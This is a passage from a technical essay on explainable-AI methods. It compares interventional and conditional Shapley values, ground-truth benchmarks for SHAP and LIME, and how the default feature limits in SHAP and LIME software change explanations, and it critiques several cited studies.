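In the last row, the negative score for $x_2$ comes entirely from an output that no real input would produce. Auditors who rely on interventional scores can therefore draw wrong conclusions about how a model treats real people.

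The conditional scores avoid this because they use only realistic inputs, but for the same reason they can't distinguish a model that uses $x_1$ from one that uses $x_2$. The two models' outputs differ only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. That could matter a great deal if the correlation later breaks down, for example because one of two sensors fails.

Sarpong and Commey mention a compromise that calculates the interventional quantity but fills in absent features only with values that make the input realistic. This doesn't help when one feature is an exact copy of the other. If $x_2$ is 1, the only realistic input is (1, 1), so the compromise gives the same scores as the conditional version.

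### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on whether the user wants scores that are "true to the model" (interventional) or "true to the data" (conditional). They compare the two using linear models, because a feature's interventional score is then just its coefficient times the distance of its value from its average.

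In one simulation, the model is $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, all three features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have a correlation of $\rho$ and the first is independent of both, the conditional scores work out as

$$\phi_1=1,\qquad \phi_2=2+\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3=3-\frac{\rho}{2}$$

As the correlation approaches 1, the scores of both correlated features approach 2.5, although one feature's coefficient is 50 per cent larger than the other's.

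Chen and colleagues then used health survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI among the features to explain, its interventional scores were zero, but its conditional scores were not, and the other features' conditional scores became relatively smaller. The length of a conditional explanation therefore depends partly on which columns the analyst includes, even if the model never receives them.

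Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional scores could help to detect bias, since a model might depend indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out. But a non-zero conditional score for race shows only that race correlates with features that matter to the model. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS has the same weakness, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for a sensitive characteristic.

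They also tested each version on a task meant to suit it. For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

This result was close to guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model lowers the log-odds by exactly the feature's interventional score, so no other ranking can do better. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature while all the others stay the same. It shows that interventional scores predict how the model's output responds to such a change, but not that following them would be good advice for a borrower whose income and debts change together.

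For the second task, they used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, summed their activity and added noise to simulate a drug response, then trained a Lasso model to predict it. Ranking genes by their average conditional score found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional score. The Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it can miss a gene that matters and keep a correlated one that doesn't. Conditional scores give the missed gene some credit because it is correlated with the gene the model kept.

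When Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which tends to spread its coefficients over correlated features, the interventional scores also spread credit over those features. So the conditional scores did better on this task partly because they corrected for the choice of model.

Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explanation, where people want the model itself explained. That seems right if the complaint is that scores misdescribe a model, since a method that gives BMI a nonzero score in a model that doesn't use it can hardly be describing the model's computation, though defenders of the conditional version can reply that they never meant to describe that computation.

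### Estimating the conditional version

Conditional scores are also harder to calculate, because they require modelling how the features depend on each other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), by Kumar and colleagues, lists this extra modelling as the main difficulty with conditional methods, and also lists the unrealistic inputs of interventional methods as a problem.

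One way to handle absent features is to use background rows that match the input on the known features. With continuous features, the only match may be the input's own row. Knowing any single feature then identifies the row and fixes the output, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. An applicant with 20 features would get 20 equal scores, even if the model used only one of them.

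Researchers avoid this by making assumptions about the data. According to Chen and colleagues, Aas and colleagues fitted normal distributions and related models, while Frye and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs. The scores then depend on the quality of this second model as well as on the model being explained. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that shapr, a package with many conditional estimators, doesn't give confidence intervals with established guarantees. The paper provides such intervals for a feature's importance across a whole dataset.

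### Nearly duplicate features

Real datasets seldom contain exact copies, but they often contain near-copies, such as the same quantity from two sensors. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, claimed in February that exact Shapley values generally fail to treat such features consistently. They model a near-copy as

$$x_j=\alpha x_i+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,Z$$

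where $Z$ is independent noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and $\alpha$ approaches 1. Their argument assumes a smooth model of the form $h(x_i)+h(x_j)+\lambda q(x_i,x_j)$, where $q$ is an interaction such as $x_ix_j$ and $\lambda$ isn't zero. It uses the conditional value function. They argue that the leftover noise affects the two features' conditional expectations differently, so a gap between their scores can persist as the features converge.

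The proof is only a sketch and doesn't calculate the scores for any model. With two features, the gap between their Shapley values is $v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})$. If both features are standard normal, the product term contributes $\lambda\alpha(x_i^2-x_j^2)$ to the conditional gap. This contribution vanishes as $x_i$ and $x_j$ converge, and the contributions from $h$ also cancel in the limit, so the suggested model doesn't support the claim with two features.

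Interventional scores can differ between two features however similar the features are, even if the model contains no interaction between them. For example, if a model outputs $x_i$ and ignores $x_j$, their scores are $x_i$ and 0.

Sengupta and colleagues also describe the requirement in two ways. Their proof requires the two scores to become equal, while their formal statement requires the remaining scores to match those computed after merging the two features into one. If merging means deleting the copy, the two versions conflict in the earlier example. When $x_1$ is the model's only feature, its score is 1/2. The interventional method also gives $x_1$ a score of 1/2, but the two features' scores are unequal. The conditional scores are equal, but $x_1$ receives only 1/4.

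The experiments used DeepSHAP, which approximates SHAP scores for neural networks, with 100 background samples, so they didn't test exact conditional scores. In data on human movement with one sensor reading duplicated, DeepSHAP gave the original a score of 0.33 and the copy 0.31.

Near-copies also cause a problem when a developer retrains a model. If two features are equal, a model that outputs $x_1$ is as accurate as one that outputs $x_2$, so chance may decide which one training produces. Interventional scores describe each model correctly, but the two features' scores swap between the models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, point out that if two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single ranking without ties can match both.

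They report unstable importance rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. The rankings cover a whole dataset, not a single prediction. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order isn't clear. However, an average over many models doesn't describe the particular model that rejected an applicant, and conditional scores already give a tie for exact copies of a feature.

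### What SHAP software does by default

For tree models, SHAP's documentation lists the default setting as "auto". The interventional option requires background data, but the path-dependent option can instead use the training counts stored in the trees. A user who supplies no background data must therefore get path-dependent scores. With background data, the default is interventional according to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022). *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* describes the interventional version as the default in recent releases.

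Two analysts can therefore get different kinds of score from the same software and model because only one supplied background data. Path-dependent scores are neither interventional nor conditional. In the example with the copied feature, a tree that splits only on $x_1$ gives path-dependent scores of 1/2 and 0, the same as the interventional ones. In a deeper tree, the counts at a lower split include only the training examples that reached it, so the scores partly reflect correlations with features used in higher splits.

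The background data also affect the scores, because changing the rows changes the average. SHAP may use only a sample of the rows a user supplies. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released on 28 May, added a message for when this happens.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) listed at least four different Shapley values for explaining models, by Sarpong and Commey's count, and recommended that researchers name the one they use. For a tree model, that means reporting the setting used for absent features and the background data along with the scores.

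## Experiments where the correct attribution is known

A common way to check attribution scores is to remove the highest-scoring features and record how far the output falls. But the tester has to replace each removed feature with another value, and the result depends on that choice, just as the scores do. Suppose a model outputs $x_1+2x_2$ and the input is (3, 1). Against a reference point of (0, 0), the Shapley values are 3 and 2. Against (2, −1), they are 1 and 4. Each set is correct for its reference point, but a removal test that fills in zeros favours the first ranking, and one that fills in 2 and −1 favours the second. Chen and colleagues' test on LendingClub applicants favoured interventional scores for the same reason.

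Removing one feature at a time can also mislead when features interact. When both features of OR are active, for example, removing either one leaves the output at 1 and makes that feature look useless. Some researchers instead retrain the model after removing features and measure the loss of accuracy. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that this can fail when features duplicate each other. If the original model used $x_1$ and a retrained model does equally well with $x_2$, the test wrongly rejects an explanation that credits $x_1$.

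A more direct test is to run the explainer on a model that uses its features in a known way. Researchers either write the model themselves or train it on data that force it to use particular features. They then measure how far the explainer's scores are from the correct ones. When features interact, researchers must first decide what the correct scores should be.

### Two standards for interacting features

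For AND and OR, with the input (1, 1) and the reference point (0, 0), we could require the two scores to add up to what the pair contributes together, or require each score to equal the drop in output when that feature alone is removed. The LIME coefficients are the ones calculated earlier, with half weight for each feature removed.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint contribution of the pair** | 1 | 1 |
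| Sum of the Shapley values | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the LIME coefficients | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| **Drop when one feature is removed** | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME coefficient of each feature | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Which explainer is more accurate depends on the standard. SHAP is exact when measured against the joint contribution but off by 1/2 when measured against the drop, while LIME is off by 1/3 in both cases.

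### Models built as a sum of known terms

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, chose the joint contribution. They use models of the form

$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j\bigl(x_{D_j}\bigr)$$

where $D_j$ is the set of features that the $j$th term uses. The value of each term is its true contribution. One of their examples is $x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+x_4/x_1$.

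LIME and SHAP return one score per feature, so neither gives a score that can be compared directly with a term like $x_4/x_1$. An algorithm called MatchEffects links each term to every score that shares a feature with it and puts everything connected into one group. It then compares the total of the group's terms with the total of its scores. In the example, $x_4/x_1$ connects the two features, so MatchEffects compares the whole output with the sum of their two scores.

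Exact interventional Shapley values meet this standard for every model of this form. Because Shapley values are linear, we can calculate them separately for each group of terms and add them up. Features outside a group get zero for that group, and by completeness the scores of the features inside it add up to the group's contribution minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back before comparing the sum with the group's contribution. If the average they add back comes from the same background rows as the one in the Shapley values, the error is zero however strongly the features interact.

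The test does not address the criticism that Shapley values leave out how features combine, because AND, OR and the mean all pass. The errors it detects in SHAP come from estimation, for example from querying the model on only a sample of the altered copies.

The comparison has a different weakness for LIME, which can fail even when it has the slope right. Carmichael and Scheirer multiply LIME's coefficient by the feature's value to get a contribution. At $x_4=0$, this gives 0 whatever the coefficient, but the term $e^{x_4}$ contributes 1. If $x_4$ ranges evenly from −1 to 1, SHAP's score at that point is about −0.18, and adding back the term's true average of about 1.18 gives exactly 1. LIME gets no such correction. Carmichael and Scheirer did notice that some explained curves had the right shape but the wrong height.

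The researchers generated 2,000 synthetic models with between 2 and 1,024 features, and up to 95 per cent of a model's features were unused. Each term involved at most three features, and the features varied independently. The researchers switched off SHAP's feature selection and let LIME score every feature, because they wanted faithful explanations even if they were long.

They measured error as the Euclidean distance and the cosine distance between the true contributions and the scores. Euclidean distance grows with the size of the mismatch. Cosine distance compares only direction, so doubling every score would not change it. It is 0 if the scores are in the right proportions, 1 if the two sets are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

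The comparison also included three other explainers:

- SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values, using the method that Aas, Jullum and Løland developed.
- MAPLE fits a linear model to training rows that a tree ensemble treats as similar to the input.
- PDP, short for partial dependence plot, averages the model's output while holding one feature fixed.

SHAP's attributions were the closest to the correct ones on both measures. LIME was more accurate than MAPLE on one measure and less accurate on the other. For every explainer, the error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction.

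SHAP got worse as interactions increased because of sampling noise; exact Shapley values would have had no error. In a model without interactions, KernelSHAP's linear surrogate fits every perturbed copy of the input perfectly, so any large enough sample gives the exact values. With interactions, the surrogate no longer fits every copy, so the estimates depend on which copies are sampled. More features increase this noise because a sample of practical size then covers a smaller share of the possible copies.

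LIME's averages are hard to compare with SHAP's because the explainers often failed to return an explanation. SHAP explained 91 per cent of the synthetic models and LIME only 39 per cent. LIME often failed because it altered inputs to values for which a model's formula was undefined. LIME seemed to improve as features were added, but only because the large models it could explain were simpler.

### Results on real data

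*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?* (2023) by the same two researchers reports tests on Boston house prices, COMPAS data, home-loan applications from the credit-scoring company FICO, and reduced-size images of handwritten digits. For the tabular data, they trained generalized additive models (GAMs), which sum smooth curves, and neural networks with a separate small network for each term. The figures are average cosine distances between the attributions and the true contributions.

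| Data and model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston, neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.000 | not run | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.001 | not run | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO, GAM | 0.003 | not run | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| FICO, neural network | 0.001 | not run | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
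| Digits, neural network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

SHAP's lead is very large, but the Boston and COMPAS models contained hardly any interactions. A second measure shows this. It is 1 when every term matches a single score and 1/2 when every term is a pair of features matched with two scores. It was 0.98 for Boston, 0.97 for COMPAS, 0.66 for FICO and 0.50 for the digits. SHAP did worst on the digits, where every term combined two pixels and there were 120 pixels to score. Like the other four explainers, SHAP got the sign of some contributions wrong in its worst explanation of the digits model.

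Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse than SHAP, since SHAPR accounts for correlated features. But SHAPR's conditional scores give credit to features that merely correlate with the ones a term uses, which counts as an error under this standard. In the synthetic data, features were independent, so the exact conditional and interventional scores would be the same, and SHAPR's extra error must have come from its estimates.

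One of LIME's less excusable failures involved a network that predicted Boston house prices partly from a feature based on the share of Black residents in each area. SHAP closely matched that feature's effect, while LIME recovered little more than the feature's average contribution, so an auditor looking for discrimination would have learned far less from LIME.

These results are several years old, but Selbæk and Hammer's 2026 test also put SHAP ahead of LIME, mainly because LIME's curves were too shallow. Carmichael and Scheirer's answer to whether these tools can explain additive models is a "nuanced 'no'". They argue that a tool that fails on such simple models should not do better on ordinary neural networks, which have more interactions. They also accept that passing the test cannot prove an explainer faithful to every model.

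### How often interactions turn up

In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) looked for interactions in trained models without knowing in advance which ones were there. They started from Break Down, which fixes features at the input's values one at a time and reports how much each adds to the prediction. A Shapley value is the average of these additions over all orders in which the features can be fixed.

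They explain why a random forest gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 per cent chance of surviving the *Titanic*.

| Method | Age | Sex | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down: sex, class, age | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Break Down: sex, age, class | 0.27 | −0.19 | 0.48 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| LIME | −0.16 | 0.41 | −0.03 |

Travelling second class lowers the boy's predicted chance of survival if we add it before his age, and raises it strongly if we add it afterwards, because in the forest's predictions being a small child helped much more in second class than in third. Gosiewska and Biecek also take the disagreement between LIME and SHAP as a sign of interactions. However, all three of LIME's signs are the reverse of SHAP's, as they would be if LIME's scores were for dying instead of surviving, so I'd put little weight on that row.

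Their own method, iBreakDown, measures how much each pair of features adds beyond the two separate effects, which is the discrete derivative behind the interaction indices. iBreakDown sorts single features and pairs by the size of these effects, then works down the list, skipping anything that contains a feature already used. For the boy, it reports age and class as a pair adding 53.5 percentage points. That leaves about 2 points for sex, whose effect was −19 points when it came first. Sex must therefore also interact with the other two features, but the new explanation doesn't show this.

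For a larger test, Gosiewska and Biecek trained four models on each of 28 datasets and explained 50 predictions from each model, 5,600 in all. Three of the models were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. At depth 1, each tree uses a single feature, so the sum contains no interactions between features.

| Model | Explanations with an interaction (of 1,400) | Share |
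|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 | 15% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 | 51% |

They state that about 71 per cent of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to 2,036 out of 5,600, or 36 per cent. For the three kinds of model that can contain interactions, the share is 44 per cent.

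The 205 detections at depth 1 look like false alarms, and 192 of them come from four datasets. Gosiewska and Biecek blame correlations in the data. Another possible cause is that boosted classifiers normally add up log-odds. Converting this sum into a probability makes the features interact, because the same addition to the log-odds changes a probability of 50 per cent more than one of 95 per cent.

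The method can also miss interactions, because it lists a pair only if the joint effect is larger than the separate effect of either feature. With a reference point of (0, 0), the pair in AND scores 1 and the single features score 0, so iBreakDown finds the interaction. For OR, all three effects have a size of 1, and a slightly stronger single feature would hide the interaction. But the method as described sets no minimum size, so an interaction between two features that barely matter counts as much as the one between the boy's age and class. The benchmark shows that interactions are common in models of this kind, but it can't show how often an additive explanation would have misled anyone.

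### Planting a feature the model has to use

Zhou and colleagues controlled the training data instead of the model. They collected photographs of similar-looking birds, such as common terns and Forster's terns, and shuffled the labels so that the species no longer predicted them. They then altered every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. A network could do better than chance only by detecting the alteration. They trained 100 networks, and 70 reached more than 95 per cent accuracy.

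For those networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the altered region. Zhou and colleagues divided the sum of the absolute scores inside the region by the sum for the whole image. They tested LIME, SHAP and three gradient-based methods, and none came consistently close to 100 per cent. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40 per cent of the image, an average of 69 per cent of SHAP's attribution fell inside it, compared with the 40 per cent expected from random scores.

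This is some of the most direct evidence that SHAP spreads scores over features a decision doesn't depend on, at least in images. But the measure is harsh when there are many features. Suppose the region covers a tenth of an image, every pixel inside it scores 1 and every pixel outside scores 0.1. Anyone looking at the map would spot the region immediately, but it would hold only 53 per cent of the attribution because the faint scores outside add up.

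More worryingly, SHAP located watermarks better when they were more visible. People use attributions to find artefacts they haven't noticed, which are likely to be faint. The methods also tended to do worse on photographs without a watermark, even though its absence was the reason the network gave a negative label. LIME measures the effect of greying out patches of a photograph, which can hide a watermark but never create one.

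In a further test, Zhou and colleagues varied how well the species predicted the label. If the species alone gives an accuracy of at most $r$ and the network's accuracy is nearly perfect, the altered region's share of the total Shapley value is at least $1.5-r$. At $r=0.8$, the region should get at least 70 per cent. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for other alterations. However, the bound applies to shares of the network's accuracy over many images, while SHAP divides up the network's output for one image, so SHAP's attributions could fall below the bound without being wrong.

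Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers try out an explanation tool before relying on it, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that the tool finds it. This tests the tool on the kind of data and artefact the developer cares about, which a general benchmark may not include.

### Features that help the model but don't predict the outcome

A model can also depend on a feature that doesn't predict the outcome by itself, which statisticians call a suppressor variable. Suppose one scale weighs people in their clothes and another weighs the clothes alone. The best estimate of a person's weight subtracts the second reading from the first, even though the weight of the clothes doesn't predict the person's weight by itself.

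If a person is 1 kg heavier than average and their clothes are 2 kg heavier than average, the reading for the clothed person is 3 kg above average and the reading for the clothes alone is 2 kg above. The interventional Shapley values are 3 for the first reading and −2 for the second. Conditional Shapley values also give the second reading, the suppressor, a nonzero score. If the person's weight and the clothes' weight are normally distributed with equal variance, the conditional values are 1.25 and −0.25.

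*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) treats a non-zero score for a suppressor as a false positive. In one example, a model detects epilepsy in one region of the brain and uses a sensor over a healthy region to cancel noise. A doctor who saw both regions highlighted might conclude that both were diseased.

The explanation would describe the model correctly even though the doctor would draw the wrong conclusion about the patient. In the weighing example, adding 1 kg to the second reading lowers the output by 1 kg, so a score of zero for that reading would misdescribe the model. Tests with suppressors therefore measure both whether scores are faithful to the model and whether they identify features that are relevant in the data.

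Gjølbye and colleagues' remedy, PatternLocal, starts from a linear surrogate such as LIME's or KernelSHAP's. It replaces each coefficient $w_i$ with

$$a_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,\tilde y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde y)}$$

where $\tilde y$ is the surrogate's output and the covariance and variance come from training rows near the input. For the two scales, the coefficients of 1 and −1 become 1 and 0 if we use all the rows, because the weight of the clothes doesn't vary with the person's weight.

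In their worked example, Gjølbye and colleagues claim that the suppressor's score is zero whatever the size of the neighbourhood, but their derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, which change when only nearby rows are used. If the person's weight and the clothes' weight each have a variance of 1, and rows are weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores for the two readings are 2/3 and −1/3. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the scores become equal and opposite again, so PatternLocal removes suppressors best when the neighbourhood is largest.

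The main benchmark has 40,000 small images per scenario, in which a classifier has to recognize Tetris-like shapes against a noisy background. In half of the scenarios, the noise is smooth, so background pixels next to a shape help the classifier estimate how much of the shape's brightness is noise. Gjølbye and colleagues count only the shape's pixels as correct. They tuned every method's settings on separate images whose correct attributions were known, which a user with real data couldn't do.

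PatternLocal clearly beat LIME and the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of shapes or when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and smooth noise, two simple edge-detection filters matched or beat PatternLocal. The filters never query the classifier, so they would produce the same picture even if the classifier ignored the shapes. A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence of faithfulness, although a picture that scores well may still be what the doctor needs. The filters failed on a second set of images, brain scans with artificial lesions, because the lesions had no clear edges.

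### SHAP on features inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) applied SHAP to features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognize. This autoencoder had 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

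Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. One was linear and the other was a small neural network. They calculated SHAP scores for the probes, then tested the features by steering, which means increasing one feature inside GPT-2 and letting the model continue from there. They measured how much this changed GPT-2's likelihood of producing "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

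Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the size of its steering effect was 0.256 for the linear probe and 0.279 for the neural network. SHAP did not predict the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. SHAP agreed much better with other attribution methods than with steering, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

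The experiment doesn't show that SHAP's attributions for the probes were wrong, because the steering effects come from GPT-2. A feature can help a probe recognize a positive review even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word.

Averaging also explains much of the failure on direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 reviews. For the linear probe, that average is

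$$\Phi_j=w_j(\bar x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average over those reviews and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the two averages differ only by chance, and chance decides the sign of $\Phi_j$. The probe's weights don't have this problem, and they did predict the direction of steering, with a correlation of 0.41.

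Scores for single reviews avoid the averaging and are closer to how people normally use SHAP. For each of 100 reviews, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off one feature at a time and compared the effects with that review's scores. Among active features, the correlations were weak but positive. For direction, they were 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. For importance, they were 0.20 and 0.08.

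They also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the features whose activity had changed with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of cases. They suggest that deleting a word makes small changes to many features, each too slight for SHAP to detect.

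## How many features the software returns by default

Carmichael and Scheirer turned off the feature limits in LIME and SHAP, but people who keep the default settings can get much shorter explanations. For tabular data, LIME and KernelSHAP now both return at most ten features by default, whatever the model. In KernelSHAP, this limit also changes the scores of the features that remain.

### How LIME picks ten features

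For tabular data, LIME by default makes 5,000 altered copies of the input and includes at most ten features in the explanation, according to its Python documentation. The `feature_selection` setting controls how LIME picks those features. Its default, "auto", uses one of two procedures, depending on the feature limit.

If the limit is six or lower, LIME uses forward selection. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the surrogate's fit. This is slow because LIME has to fit a regression for each remaining feature at every step. Choosing 6 features out of 23 takes 123 regressions, and choosing 10 out of 107 would take 1,025. If the limit is above six, LIME fits one regression to all the features and keeps those with the largest coefficients.

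With its default limit of ten features, LIME therefore uses the second procedure. It uses the Lasso, which Ribeiro and colleagues described in their paper, only if the user asks for it.

The two procedures can choose different features. LIME draws categories according to their frequency in the training data, so few altered copies share an applicant's rare category. If a feature has a coefficient of $\beta$ and is present in a share $q$ of the copies, adding it to the surrogate reduces the average squared error by about $\beta^2q(1-q)$. Suppose a rare category has a coefficient of 0.2 and is present in 5 per cent of copies, while a common one has a coefficient of 0.1 and is present in half. The reductions are 0.0019 and 0.0025, so forward selection picks the common category first, although the rare one has the larger coefficient. Lowering the limit from seven to six can therefore change which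 features appear as well as how many.

### KernelSHAP's new default

In SHAP's Python software, the `l1_reg` setting limits how many features KernelSHAP returns. Its old default, also called "auto", selected features only if KernelSHAP had queried the model on less than 20 per cent of the possible altered copies. In that case, it used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a better fit and penalises each extra feature, so the number of features depended on the model and the input.

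By default, KernelSHAP queries a model with $d$ features on $2d+2048$ copies. That is 25 per cent of the possible copies for 13 features and 13 per cent for 14, so models with up to 13 features kept all their scores under the old default.

SHAP's developers announced long ago that they would replace this rule. A notebook for Contextual AI, another explanation library, contains a warning that KernelSHAP would switch to "num_features(10)" in version 0.29. In a release note reposted by NewReleases, the developers said only that the change would happen "eventually".

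According to SHAP's documentation, the default changed in version 0.47.0, released on 5 March 2025. The change isn't in that version's release notes. An analyst who upgraded could have received a different explanation for the same model and applicant without knowing why.

The new limit removes no scores from models with ten or fewer features. Models with 11 to 13 features used to keep all their scores and can now lose one to three of them. With 11 features, KernelSHAP can query every possible copy within its default budget, so it could calculate all 11 Shapley values exactly. The documentation lists no exception to the limit for this case.

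TreeSHAP doesn't fit a regression, so this setting doesn't affect it. SHAP's documentation lists permutation, partition, tree and linear as the algorithms for its general interface, which suggests that the limit mainly affects people who call KernelSHAP directly. But other software can also call KernelSHAP for the user. In the notebook, Contextual AI tried TreeSHAP on a logistic regression, then switched to KernelSHAP because TreeSHAP didn't support that model. The model had only five features, so a limit of ten would have made no difference.

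### Different packages, different counts

Other packages that offer KernelSHAP have different defaults. Seldon's Alibi library builds on the SHAP software but still uses the old "auto" rule, according to Seldon's *KernelSHAP* guide. RAPIDS, which runs KernelSHAP on graphics processors, also defaults to "auto". MindSpore, a deep-learning framework, defaults to a limit of ten features.

The R package kernelshap has no feature limit. According to RDocumentation's *kernelshap* page, it calculates exact scores for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling for models with more features. The R version of LIME makes the user choose the number of features. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, by Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, lists a default of 5,000 altered copies for tables but no default for the number of features.

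The table shows the most non-zero scores a prediction can have under each default, for models with 7, 23 and 107 input columns.

| Software | Default rule | 7 columns | 23 columns | 107 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME in Python | At most 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| KernelSHAP in Python, from version 0.47.0 | At most 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| KernelSHAP in Alibi | AIC chooses, from 14 columns up | 7 | Varies | Varies |
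| kernelshap in R | No limit | 7 | 23 | 107 |
| TreeSHAP | No limit | 7 | 23 | 107 |
| lime in R | User chooses | User chooses | User chooses | User chooses |

A count of ten in the last two columns comes from the software's default. LIME returns ten features whether a model with 23 input features uses all of them or only one. If the model uses only one, the other nine features returned have small scores due to sampling noise. The count therefore does not show how many features the decision depends on, and anyone who compares LIME's explanations with shorter ones should report the limit.

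The limit also applies to columns, which may outnumber the original variables. Developers often turn a variable such as occupation into yes-or-no columns, one for each value. An analyst can add up the scores of those columns to get a score for occupation, but the total omits any column that didn't make the top ten. Alibi's users can avoid this by grouping the columns first, so that KernelSHAP calculates one score for the whole variable.

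### What the limit does to KernelSHAP's scores

According to SHAP's documentation, KernelSHAP's scores satisfy completeness, with no exception listed for explanations with a feature limit. Suppose a model adds up 20 features that each contribute 0.05 to a prediction, for a total of 1. If KernelSHAP keeps ten features and their scores must still add up to 1, the average score is 0.1, twice the true contribution, and the other ten features get zero.

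We can work out how KernelSHAP divides the missing credit, assuming that it queries every possible copy and then refits the features it has kept. Its weights depend only on how many features are on. So for any scores $\psi_i$ that have the right total,

$$\text{error}(\psi)=\text{error}(\phi)+c\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\psi_i-\phi_i)^2$$

where the error is the weighted sum of squared errors, $\phi_i$ are the Shapley values and $c$ is a positive constant. The features left out have $\psi_i=0$. To minimise the error, the $K$ remaining features must share the missing credit equally:

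$$\psi_i=\phi_i+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\ \text{left out}}\phi_j$$

This formula also applies to models with interactions. For the loan applicant with all three risk factors, the Shapley values are 0.67 for loan amount and 0.17 each for housing and education. If KernelSHAP keeps only loan amount and housing, their scores become 0.75 and 0.25, and education gets zero even though it has the same role as housing in the lender's rule.

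Every remaining feature gains the same amount, whatever its own score. If a model has 107 columns and the 97 left out have Shapley values of 0.01 each, each of the remaining ten gains 0.097. If one of those ten had a Shapley value of −0.05, its score in the explanation would be about 0.05, which has the wrong sign.

The size of the distortion depends on the sum of the missing features' scores. If that sum is 0.05, each of the ten remaining scores rises by 0.005, which hardly matters. The change can also be small when the missing features have large positive and negative scores that cancel out, but then the explanation leaves out features that mattered, even though the remaining scores are nearly right.

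When KernelSHAP applies the limit, a zero also becomes harder to interpret. KernelSHAP still returns a number for every column, so a model with 107 columns gets at least 97 zeros. Some may belong to columns the model never uses and others to columns that narrowly missed the top ten. An auditor who finds a zero for race should rerun KernelSHAP with the limit set to the number of columns before concluding that the model ignores race.

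The limit has a statistical justification. KernelSHAP uses 2,262 altered copies by default for 107 features, so many of the small scores may be mostly noise, and setting them to zero removes that noise. The R package kernelshap instead keeps all the scores and reports a standard error for each, so users can see which small scores are too uncertain to interpret. It samples until the largest standard error is less than 0.5 per cent of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, or until it has done 100 rounds.

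### LIME loses part of the total instead

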